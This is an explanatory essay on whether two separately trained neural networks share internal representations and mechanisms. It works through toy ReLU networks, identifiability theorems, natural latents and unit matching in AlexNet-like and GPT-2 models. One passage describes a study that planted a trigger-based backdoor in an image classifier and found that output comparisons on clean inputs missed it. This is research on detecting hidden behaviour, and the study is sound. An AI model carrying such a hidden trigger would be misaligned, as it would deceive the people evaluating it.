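# Matching the Internals of Two Separately Trained Neural Networks

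## What does it mean for two networks to compute the same thing in the same way?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of a chain of simpler functions called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. Each entry in that list belongs to one unit, or neuron, and its value for a given input is the unit's activation. "Activation" can also mean the whole list. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods for comparing networks, defines a layer's representation as a table of activations with one row per input and one column per unit.

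Training adjusts the weights in those sums until the outputs come close to the right answers. The weights start at random values determined by a number called the seed. Two runs that differ only in the seed produce networks with the same design, which may give nearly the same outputs even though their weights and units look unrelated. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) treats such networks as the simplest population in which to ask whether a finding about one model holds for another. Even in these networks, the third unit of a layer in one need not play the same role as the third unit of that layer in the other. Comparing the internals therefore first requires a map, which is a function from the activations of one network to the activations of the other. A correspondence is a map together with the claim that the matched parts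 play the same role in both networks.

### Units, features and the residual stream

Units are hard to match because a unit often has no single function. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) distinguish units from features, which are properties of the input that a network encodes, such as a curve in an image or the gender of a word. They consider three definitions of "feature" without firmly committing to any, but they usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, which is a fixed pattern across many units whose strength varies with the input.

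A layer can encode more features than it has units, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. In one experiment, they trained a very small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. This causes interference, because an active feature looks like a slight activation of its neighbours, but rare features seldom occur together and the network can filter out much of the noise. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the typical regime as one with far fewer active features than units and far fewer units than features. It adds that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Because of superposition, two networks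 may encode the same features while each of their units mixes a different handful of them.

Transformers, the design behind most language models, add a further complication. Their layers communicate through a running sum, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer reads the current total, computes something from it and adds the result. In principle, the coordinates of this sum are arbitrary. One could multiply the activations by an invertible matrix and the weights that read them by its inverse, and the outputs would be unchanged. However, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that individual coordinates are special in trained transformers, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that normalises each coordinate separately.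 In layers that apply a nonlinear function unit by unit, the coordinates are special by design, so there it makes more sense to ask what a single unit does.

### What a correspondence would be good for

The main practical reason to ask whether two networks work in the same way is to save computation. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) point out that finding the algorithm inside a large model takes an infeasible amount of computation. If a small model could be shown to work in the same way as a large one, an explanation of the small model would apply to both. They hope for a similar saving on hard tasks, which might break up into simpler ones that a model solves by the same means.

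Trott's motive is scientific. A researcher who finds a circuit (the subset of components that produces a network's behaviour on some task) in GPT-2 needs a further argument before applying the finding to other language models. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem of checking an explanation of a single network. Interpretability researchers often replace part of a network with a simplified version they can read. The replacement may reproduce the original activations almost perfectly but compute them by approximate shortcuts, in which case the researchers have explained a different algorithm from the one they meant to explain.

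### Four claims that are easy to run together

These uses call for different strengths of sameness. "The two networks do the same thing" can mean any of the following:

1. **Equal outputs on the training distribution.** The networks agree on inputs of the kind that they saw in training.
2. **Equal outputs on all inputs.** They are the same mathematical function.
3. **Matching representations.** A map of some stated class takes the activations at a layer of one network to those at a layer of the other.
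4. **Matching mechanisms.** Matched parts have matched causal roles: changing a part of one network affects its output in the way that changing the matched part affects the output of the other.

Agreement between two networks on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that they agree on all inputs. One network may have a backdoor, a hidden rule that applies only when the input contains a special trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs of house numbers and taught it to label any picture containing a small black diamond as a 9. Comparisons that used only pictures without the diamond did not detect the backdoor. Networks without backdoors can also differ on untested inputs. Klabunde and colleagues note that high agreement may simply reflect easy test inputs, and that unusual inputs tend to reveal differences.

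If two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step alone accounts for the difference. Networks that give the same outputs can also have different representations. Even matching representations don't show that two networks use the same mechanism, because a layer may hold information that the rest of the network ignores. A map between the networks can match that information without matching anything that affects the output.

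### Three small networks for the absolute value

A toy case shows how the claims come apart. The function ReLU returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Each of these networks has one input x and two ReLU units, and is meant to compute |x|:

- A(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
- B(x) = ½ ReLU(−2x) + ⅓ ReLU(3x)
- C(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 10) + 10

The table gives the activations of the two units, in the order in which they appear in the formula, and then the output.

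| Input x | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (4, 0), output 4 | (0, 12), output 4 | (4, 14), output 4 |
| −3 | (0, 3), output 3 | (6, 0), output 3 | (0, 7), output 3 |
| −20 | (0, 20), output 20 | (40, 0), output 20 | (0, 0), output 10 |

B is A with its units swapped and rescaled. B's first unit is always twice A's second, B's second is always three times A's first, and B's output weights of ½ and ⅓ cancel these factors. The matching units also have the same causal roles. On the input −3, setting either A's second unit or B's first unit to zero lowers that network's output from 3 to 0. On the input 4, neither change has any effect. All four claims hold for this pair, although this isn't obvious from a glance at the weights.

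C agrees with A for every x at or above −10. Below −10, both of C's units output 0, so C's output stays at 10. If all the training inputs were above −10, testing on similar inputs would not distinguish the two networks.

A and C have identical first units but different second units. A's second unit falls to zero as x rises to zero, while C's keeps growing. For x ≥ −10, A's second unit equals C's first unit, minus C's second unit, plus 10. (On the input −3, that is 0 − 7 + 10 = 3.) C's activations therefore map exactly to A's over this range, even though the units do not match one to one. Setting the second unit of each network to zero shows the mismatch. On the input −3, A then outputs 0 and C outputs 10.

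### How much freedom the map should have

Whether A and C "match" evidently depends on which maps one allows. From strictest to loosest, the usual classes are these:

| Class of map | What it may do | A and B | A and C, for x ≥ −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Shuffle the units | No | No |
| Reordering with rescaling | Shuffle the units and multiply each by its own positive factor | Yes | No |
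| Rotation | Turn or mirror the whole activation space, keeping distances and angles | No | No |
| Affine | Apply any invertible linear map, then add a constant shift | Yes | Yes |
| Arbitrary | Anything | Yes | Yes |

The tests are not fully nested. Every reordering is also a rotation in this broad sense, but stretching one unit by 2 and another by 3 is not, so A and B fail the rotation test despite being so alike. As x increases from −10, the activations of A trace two straight arms that meet at a right angle, and those of C trace two arms that meet at 135 degrees. An affine map can widen the right angle to 135 degrees, which no rotation can do.

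Two networks are strongly aligned if their individual units match one to one, up to order and rescaling, and weakly aligned if their representations agree up to an affine map. A and B are strongly aligned, while A and C are only weakly aligned, and only on part of the line.

Each broader class of maps makes a match easier to find but less informative. Affine maps are the broadest class that Klabunde and colleagues find in common use. Even invertible linear maps have been criticized, because they can map almost any representation onto any other when a layer has more units than there are test inputs. An arbitrary map could recover the input x from A's activations by subtracting the second unit from the first, then compute any other network's activations from x. Such a map would show only that A had kept the information about the input. There may be no map in the other direction, since C's activations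 are (0, 0) at both x = −20 and x = −30, and no function can recover A's activations from them.

### When are two mechanisms the same?

For x ≥ −10, C's second unit outputs x + 10, so C computes twice the positive part of x, minus x. A adds the positive part of x to the negative part. One could describe these as two different algorithms or as one algorithm written in two ways.

Computer scientists had already met this difficulty with algorithms. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise equivalence relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder, while another, closer to Euclid's own text, repeatedly subtracts. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm.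 On a Turing machine, an idealised elementary computer, with numbers written as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference disappears. Whether the two versions count as the same therefore depends on the level of detail, and Blass and his colleagues argue that it can also depend on what one wants the algorithm for.

Claims that two networks share a mechanism can still be meaningful, but whoever makes one has to name a level of description. Sun and Toneva speak of an "interpretation" rather than an algorithm and explicitly tie it to a chosen level of abstraction, because definitions without one turned out to be pathological.

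Trott separates five things that components in two models might share: a function, a position (the same layer or the same relative depth), the point in training when they emerge, a pattern of connections to other components, or a region of weight space. He treats a shared function as the minimum. His best candidate for a component that generalises across models is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word or word fragment and raises the predicted probability of whatever followed it. Induction heads appear in models of various sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths, with similar connections to other components. Two heads could share all of these properties and their networks could still use their output differently.

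### The proposal for a "mechanistic correspondence"

A more abstract version of the problem led to a proposal for studying it in trained models. In late 2024 John Wentworth posted *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* on the forum LessWrong. The post describes two Bayesian agents, idealised learners that revise probabilities from evidence, who study the same spreadsheet. They reach the same predictions but may explain the data with different latent variables, quantities that a model posits without observing them. The question is when the first agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever model the second has built.

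Each agent's latent must make the columns independent of one another once it is known. The second agent can use the entire row except for one column as its latent, because any set of variables is independent given all but one of them. To guarantee a translation, the first agent's latent must therefore be computable from the row with any one column missing. The temperature of a room, read by many good thermometers, comes close to meeting both conditions. The conditions are also nearly sufficient, since they guarantee a translation up to some independent noise. According to the post, however, arguably small differences in prediction can sometimes make the theorems fail badly. This matters for real networks, whose predictions never agree perfectly. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) later set out the theory at greater length.

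In a comment on the post, someone who mentioned past work on model internals at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested taking two AIs trained on the same prediction task, such as predicting the next token (a word or word fragment) of web text, and trying to match their internal structure. The commenter was unsure what conditions the match should satisfy, but suggested that the ideal was a "mechanistic correspondence", meaning something like a heuristic argument (a reasoned case that need not be a proof) that both models give the same output distribution on the same input. Causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by swapping activations that the explanation treats as interchangeable, might be a way to check this.

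The map must fit, and the matched internals must also explain why the outputs agree. For A and C, the explanation has two steps. First, ReLU(−x) always equals ReLU(x) − x. Second, C's second unit equals x + 10 as long as x + 10 is not negative. Substituting both into the formulas gives equal outputs for x ≥ −10. The second step also shows that the outputs start to differ below x = −10, which comparing them only on larger inputs would not reveal.

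## Must two networks with the same outputs have matching internals?

In general, no. Anyone can take a trained network, change its weights in a way that leaves every output intact, and obtain a second network with different activations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, list several such changes for ReLU networks:

| Change to a layer | What keeps the outputs the same |
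|---|---|
| Reorder the units | Reorder the next layer's weights to match |
| Multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive factor | Divide its outgoing weights by that factor |
| Copy a unit | Halve the outgoing weights of the original and the copy |
| Add a unit with arbitrary incoming weights | Set its outgoing weights to zero |
| Change the first layer's weights along a direction in which the training inputs never vary | Nothing further, but outputs on other inputs may change |

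The units in a ten-unit layer can be reordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the network's outputs. Reordering doesn't change the distances between activation vectors, but rescaling, copying or adding units can.

Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text, can also differ internally without changing the network's outputs. An attention head computes a "query" vector at one position and a "key" vector at another, and their dot product determines how much information flows between them. In the basic design, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by the transpose of its inverse leaves every dot product the same. For example, a query of (2, 1) and a key of (3, 4) give 10, and doubling the query to (4, 2) while halving the key to (1.5, 2) still gives 10. One can similarly transform the vectors that carry the information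 and adjust the head's output weights to undo the change.

### Same function, different geometry

Factoring out these symmetries may not be enough to make two networks' internals match. Braun and colleagues show how much the internals can vary without changing the output, using a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has two layers and no nonlinear function, so its output is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices. As in the residual stream, the coordinates of the hidden layer are arbitrary, because replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix Q. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the output weights cancel it.

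One study derived a formula for every set of weights that minimises the training error. In one example, the network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. One optimal solution has hidden activations that form the outline of an elephant when plotted, so the distances between items reflect the drawing rather than the hierarchy. Networks with the same hidden activations can also compute different functions. In simulations, how well one hidden layer linearly predicted another depended mainly on which family of solutions the two came from, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function.

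Trained networks don't usually look like elephants, so something must favour more orderly solutions. Robustness to noise in the weights does. Low error on new data doesn't, since elephant-like solutions can achieve it too, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. To see how weight noise matters, consider a network with one hidden unit that has to output its input. Its two weights could be 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1. If 0.1 is added to every weight, an input of 1 gives an output of 1.21 with the first pair and 2.02 with the second. Braun and colleagues prove that, in their linear networks, the solutions most robust to such noise all have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, which the training data fully determine. Training methods that favour small weights may therefore make networks more alike.

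They also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They could then reshape its activations on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label on the training set. They analysed which solutions exist and deliberately left open which of them training would reach.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that real search processes produced. Each network draws a single picture by taking the coordinates of a pixel and returning its colour. The original draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues rewrote it as an ordinary layered network, then trained a second network of the same design from new random weights by gradient descent, the standard method,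 until it drew the same skull. The picture covers every possible input, so the two networks agree across their whole small domain, not just on a test sample.

Because the inputs are pixel positions, one can also display each hidden unit's activation as a picture. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers of the evolved network, but only at the output of the trained one. The evolved network also has separate units that correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. Varying one of its weights may widen the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas varying a weight in the trained network distorts the image without any apparent meaning.

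The trained network might contain the same tidy features, mixed across its units by some linear map. Kumar and colleagues looked at its activations along their main directions of variation and moved its weights in random directions, which does not depend on the choice of units, and still found disorder. This makes a linear mixture less plausible, but they checked each network separately and did not fit a map between the two. The networks also came from very different search processes, one of them guided by human taste, so we can infer little from the result about how much two seeds of one training run would differ.

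### When equal outputs fix the last layer

There is a setting in which equal outputs do force matching representations. The last step of a language model turns a context x into an activation vector f(x). The model also has a vector g(y) for every possible next token y, and it gives y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Many classifiers have the same form. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that if two such models assign the same probabilities on all inputs, an invertible linear map takes the last-layer activations of one to those of the other. The proof is short:

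1. Take two tokens, a and b. Both models give the same ratio of their probabilities. The normalising constant cancels in this ratio, so taking logarithms gives (g₁(a) − g₁(b))·f₁(x) = (g₂(a) − g₂(b))·f₂(x), where the subscripts denote the two models.
2. If the activation vectors have M entries, choose M pairs of tokens and stack the M equations. With the differences between token vectors as the columns of matrices L₁ and L₂, this gives L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x).
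3. If both matrices are invertible, f₁(x) = (L₁ᵀ)⁻¹L₂ᵀf₂(x). The matrix in front of f₂(x) does not depend on x, so the same linear map works for every input.

The requirement in step 3, known as the diversity condition, can be met only if the network has at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer activation entries. A classifier with ten classes and 512 units in its last layer has too few, so it fails the condition.

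The theorem gives weak alignment at one layer and does not cover individual units or earlier layers. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were more linearly related than the earlier layers they checked. This fits the theorem, although the four models differ in width and in their predictions, so the proof does not strictly apply to them.

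### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

Two trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighting each label by its probability under one of the models. Labels with very low probability under that model therefore hardly count. Suppose two classifiers are given a picture of a cat. One gives "dog" a probability of one in a million and "truck" one in a billion, and the other swaps these two probabilities. The KL divergence is only about 0.000007, but the log-probability of "dog" differs by 6.9. The proof above uses log-probabilities, so a difference of that size can mean that the activations differ a lot.

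Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, turn this into a theorem. They start with a model in which every label's vector has the same length and each input's activation points most nearly towards the vector of its correct label. To build a second model, they shuffle the vectors among the labels and move the activations to follow. Both models still favour the correct label, but a suitable shuffle ensures that no linear map relates their activations. Lengthening the label vectors makes both models more confident and shrinks the KL divergence towards zero, while the activations stay where they were. In a numerical version, they measured linear similarity on a scale from 0 to 1:

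| Length of label vectors | KL divergence | Linear similarity of activations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss and still have dissimilar representations. Something like the shuffle also happened in practice when Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional last layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run, the cluster of trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another it lay between the cars and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the linear similarity was only 0.55. These two models show that similar performance can come with different representations, but they are not an example of the theorem's near-equal distributions, because the KL divergence between them was about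 1.1.

The last layers of two networks must be similar if their outputs are close enough by a stricter measure of distance. Nielsen and colleagues compare log-probabilities, rescaled by how much they vary, so that unlikely labels also count. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the last layers is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in the last layer and the maximum dissimilarity is 1. For the smallest GPT-2, where M is 768, the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.00065. Even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 models were not close enough for it to apply. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves a related bound using logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. This bound extends to KL divergence if no probability falls below some floor, a condition that excludes models whose differences are confined to very unlikely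 labels. Language models give most tokens a negligible probability in most contexts, so their floor would be very low.

The gap between theory and practice may narrow as networks grow. Nielsen and colleagues trained twenty networks from different seeds at each of several widths to classify points in a plane. The wider networks had closer output distributions by the stricter measure and more similar representations. But individual differences can persist even when training strongly favours a common geometry. Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, trained five digit classifiers until the last-layer activations for each digit had almost contracted to a point. They then rotated the activations of each network to fit those of another and transferred its final classification weights accordingly. In all 20 ordered pairs, the network that had supplied the weights could still be identified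 from the resulting outputs. Five small networks are modest evidence, but the result suggests that networks can still differ in real ways when their last layers fit well.

### From matching layers to matching units

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, ask when weak alignment forces strong alignment. Their theorem concerns preactivations, the weighted sums that units compute before applying ReLU. If two networks are exactly weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, then each unit that the task uses in one network's earlier layer matches a distinct unit of the other network, up to rescaling.

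The proof relies on kinks, which are abrupt changes in slope. A unit's ReLU output has a kink where its preactivation passes through zero, and if the next layer uses that output, the next layer's preactivations have a kink there too. An affine map that loses no information can neither create nor remove kinks, so if such a map relates the next layers of the two networks, their kinks must lie in the same places. If two units' preactivations are zero in the same places, one preactivation is a multiple of the other, which is the match stated in the theorem.

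The theorem also shows that at least a fraction m/d of the layer's units must match, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of used units with which any network of that design could solve the task equally well. Yamins and Nayebi treat m as a measure of how hard the task is, so harder tasks require more units to match. They also prove an approximate version, in which most of the required units still match approximately when weak alignment has small errors. This version contains a constant that they do not calculate, so researchers cannot yet use it to work out how small the errors must be for a particular network.

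Networks A and C both compute the absolute value of x when x ≥ −10, but their units do not match one to one, so they look like a counterexample. Their preactivations are also weakly aligned, because keeping the first entry of A's (x, −x) and subtracting the second from 10 gives C's (x, x + 10).

The formal definition of a used unit explains why. Its outgoing weights must not all be zero, and the inputs must fall on both sides of the boundary where its preactivation is zero. Units counted together must each also have a stretch of boundary that they share with no other. C's second unit reaches zero only at x = −10, the edge of the range, so the inputs never cross its boundary and it isn't used. A's units both cross zero, but at the same point, x = 0, so they can't both be counted. Merging them gives 2 ReLU(x) − x, which has a single kink and is how C computes the function. The task therefore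 needs only one used unit out of two, and the guarantee of m/d is one half. Exactly one pair of units matches, so A and C are consistent with the theorem.

If the inputs extend below −10, C's second unit comes into use. A has no kink to match that unit's kink at −10, so the two networks' outputs are no longer affinely related.

The theorem guarantees less than it seems to, because Yamins and Nayebi allow the rescaling factor to be negative for ReLU networks. A unit that computes ReLU(x) therefore counts as matching one that computes ReLU(−x), although the two are active on opposite inputs. Strong alignment, in the sense of matching activations, requires a positive factor.

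### From the last layer backwards

So far, the argument has assumed that the networks are weakly aligned at two layers. A further theorem, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering, starts from the last layer only. Each preactivation in a layer is a constant plus a weighted sum of the previous layer's ReLU outputs. If two networks produce the same sum, the terms need not match one to one when some units are redundant, as the merging of A's two units shows. In minimal networks, which have no such redundancy, the terms do match, except for a set of weights that random weights would fall in with probability zero. The matched terms give alignment one layer earlier, and repeating the argument aligns each earlier layer in turn.

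For minimal networks, this would mean that equal output scores fix nearly everything about the internals, down to individual units. But in the approximate version, an error at the last layer can grow with each step backwards through the network. If it can double at every layer, the squared error in the bound is about a million times larger after ten layers. Yamins and Nayebi have not estimated the growth rates for real networks.

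The name comes from an experiment by Thobani and colleagues (2025), who trained several networks similar to AlexNet, an early image classifier, from different seeds. They measured how well each layer of one network linearly predicted the same layer of another. Prediction was good before each nonlinear function, worse after it, and good again after the next layer's weighted sums, so a plot of the scores looks like the teeth of a saw. Yamins and Nayebi take this as a sign that the networks share what the task needs. On their account, each nonlinear step amplifies differences between seeds, and the next layer's weights suppress them.

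The drop in scores after ReLU also shows that the match between units was incomplete. If every unit's preactivation were a positive multiple of its partner's, ReLU would preserve the multiple and the scores would not drop. Some of the drop could come from partners whose preactivations are negative multiples of each other, which the theorem allows, and some from units without a partner.

Transformers need separate treatment because their layers communicate through the residual stream. According to Yamins and Nayebi, weak alignment still propagates backwards through the stream, but its individual coordinates need not match. Individual units do match inside the MLP branches, the parts of each layer that apply a nonlinear function unit by unit. In the attention branches, whole heads match, apart from the invertible changes to queries, keys and values described above. This would explain why Kapoor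 and colleagues (2025) found little unit-level agreement between vision transformers, since tests on the residual stream would miss the units that match. It is also compatible with Elhage, Lasenby and Olah's finding that some coordinates of the stream are special in practice, because the training algorithm can accidentally single out coordinates that have no special role in the function the network computes.

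### How realistic is minimality?

Whether these theorems apply to real networks depends largely on how close those networks are to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that a network with many parameters does not necessarily have many spare units in a layer, and they guess that the ratio m/d is often moderate or high. As evidence, they note that larger language models keep reaching lower losses, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful.

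That evidence is weaker than it looks, because m is the smallest number of used units in any network that solves the task, including networks that training would never find. The benefits of scale show that training makes good use of extra units, but a much narrower solution could still exist. If there were a solution with half as many used units, the theorem would guarantee matches for at most half the layer. In the small example of the skull networks, the evolved network needed only 24 distinct patterns, while the trained one, which had the same design, used far more. Yamins and Nayebi themselves say that settling this would take experiments such as pruning units or retraining with narrower layers.

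Training could also favour the rare sets of weights for which zippering fails. Random weights land on one of these sets with probability zero, but trained weights are not drawn at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no particular reason to expect this problem, but leave the question open. The work is also very new, dated August 2026, and they credit ChatGPT-5.5-Pro with several key ideas in the zippering proofs, which they say they verified themselves.

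Some evidence supports the idea that hard tasks leave less room for variation. Huang and colleagues (2025), whom Yamins and Nayebi cite, found that recurrent networks trained on harder tasks had more similar dynamics across seeds, even though their weights differed more. For modular addition, an easy task, researchers have described different algorithms in small trained networks. Such networks can agree on every answer while their output scores differ, in which case the zippering argument doesn't apply, because it starts from matching output scores.

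### Natural latents

All of these theorems assume networks of a particular form. Wentworth and Lorell ask what two predictors must share whatever their form. For the two Bayesian agents introduced earlier, they call a latent variable natural if it makes the observed variables independent and can be worked out when any one of those variables is missing.

With two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, it is easiest to see why these conditions allow translation. Suppose that Alice's latent can be computed from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent. For any fixed value of Bob's latent, Alice's latent is then a function of each of two independent variables. It cannot vary, because its variation would make X₁ and X₂ dependent. Alice's latent therefore has a single value for each value of Bob's, so it is a function of Bob's. If both latents are natural, the translation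 works in both directions.

The argument still holds approximately when its conditions are slightly violated. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ still share 0.01 bits of information once Bob's latent is known, and that either variable alone leaves at most 0.01 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. Then Bob's latent leaves at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further assumptions, no more general conditions would guarantee a translation.

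This robustness applies to errors in the two conditions, but small disagreements in prediction remain a concern. The shuffled classifiers of Nielsen and colleagues show how a similar problem can arise in neural networks.

Another difficulty is that much of what a network represents may not be natural. Suppose the two observed variables are the context and the next token. A language model's last-layer activation makes them independent under the model's predicted distribution, because the prediction depends on the context only through that activation. But the activation can't be worked out from the next token alone, so it fails the other condition. The language a document is written in comes closer to meeting that condition, because almost any paragraph reveals it. A telephone number that occurs once in the document would not meet it, even if the model has to represent the number to answer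 a question.

The guarantee also does not limit how complicated the translation can be. Getting Alice's latent from Bob's might take a long computation that neither of them performs, and such a map is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Applying the result to two trained networks would still require finding the activations that encode each latent, then checking that the rest of each network uses them in the same way.

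## Can the units of one network be paired with those of another?

Yamins and Nayebi prove that some units must match under certain conditions, but nobody knows how close trained networks come to meeting those conditions. Researchers can also look for matching units directly, by comparing either their responses to the same inputs or the weights that connect them to the rest of their own network.

### Matching by correlation

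The usual measure of how similarly two units respond is the correlation between their activations over a set of inputs. It is 1 if one unit's activation is a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant, and −1 if the multiple is negative. The units of networks A and B from the first section differ only in order and scale. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so these units are easy to match, and both matching pairs have a correlation of exactly 1.

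A and C are harder. On the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, A's units have activations (0, 0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0, 0), while C's have (0, 0, 1, 2) and (8, 9, 11, 12). The correlations are:

| | C's first unit | C's second unit |
|---|---|---|
| A's first unit | 1.000 | 0.953 |
| A's second unit | −0.818 | −0.953 |

If each of A's units is paired with its best match in C, both are paired with C's first unit. Graph theorists call this a semi-matching. To use each unit only once, a greedy method pairs the two most correlated units, sets them aside and repeats. This pairs the two first units, which are identical, and then the two second units, for a total of 0.047. Crossing the pairs gives a higher total, 0.135, so a method that maximises the total does not pair the identical units.

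A layer of n units has n! possible pairings, which is far too many to try one by one. The Hungarian algorithm, the standard assignment algorithm, finds the best total without listing them. It works with costs, such as one minus the correlation. Subtracting a number from a whole row or column of the cost table lowers the total of every pairing equally, so it doesn't change which pairing is best. For A and C, the steps are:

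1. Write down the costs, which are (0, 0.047) for A's first unit and (1.818, 1.953) for its second.
2. Subtract the smallest cost in each row, leaving (0, 0.047) and (0, 0.135).
3. Subtract the smallest cost in each column, leaving (0, 0) and (0, 0.09).
4. Choose a pairing that uses only zeros. The crossed pairing does, and since no cost is negative, no other pairing can beat it.

Larger tables usually need more rounds of subtraction before such a pairing appears.

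Requiring a partner for A's second unit ruled out the exact match. Ignoring the signs of the correlations would restore it, but would also rate the two second units as a 0.95 match, even though setting one to zero affects the outputs very differently from setting the other to zero. The correlations also depend on the choice of inputs. If every input is positive, both of C's units correlate perfectly with A's first unit, and A's second unit never activates, so its correlations are undefined.

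### Units in image classifiers

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers from different seeds, using a design close to AlexNet. Their accuracies on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were all between 58.6% and 58.9%. The first five layers are convolutional, which means that each unit applies one small filter at every position in the image. Li and colleagues correlated the units' responses across images and positions, comparing each layer only with the same layer of another network. For one pair of networks, they report how many units in the first had no partner in the second with a correlation above 0.5:

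| Layer | Units | Share without a partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

In the first layer, the best matches were nearly perfect, while the worst had correlations of about 0.3. Semi-matching and one-to-one assignment chose the same partner for most units. Where they disagreed, the partner chosen by one-to-one assignment was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may use different numbers of units for the same part of the task. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one-to-one assignment gives the sixth an almost unrelated partner.

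They looked for matches between small groups by predicting each unit in one network from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, predictions that used an average of 4.7 units had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units predicted nearly as well as the whole layer, with errors of 0.392 and 0.372. Clustering the units by correlation also revealed matching groups of unequal size, such as four units in one network and three in the other that all responded to green objects. A unit that matches no single unit in the other network may therefore still belong to a group that matches a group there.

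The poor fit in the later layers remains unexplained. In the fourth layer, the lowest error was 0.423, not far below the 0.488 that remained under a penalty strong enough to suppress most of the map. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had learned different things or the fitting had failed. The fitting is probably partly responsible, because moderate penalties gave lower errors than no penalty, even though an unpenalised map could use the same weights.

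### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran a similar search on language models. They recorded the activations of MLP neurons over 100 million tokens in five seeds each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. For each neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron anywhere in each of the other four models of the same size.

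With tens of thousands of candidates, we should expect some fairly high correlations even if individual neurons have no special role. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of those neurons, approximately a random rotation. They called a neuron universal if its best correlations exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5 on average. In one GPT-2 medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons were universal, or about 1.3%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. They suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but three models are too few to tell.

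Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, later counted universal neurons at three points in the training of GPT-2 small. The share rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and more than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. They used only 5 million tokens and compared the models pair by pair before averaging, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. The share also depends heavily on the threshold. At 300,000 steps, lowering the threshold to 0.4 raised the share to 11.33%, and raising it to 0.6 cut the share to 2.41%. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold.

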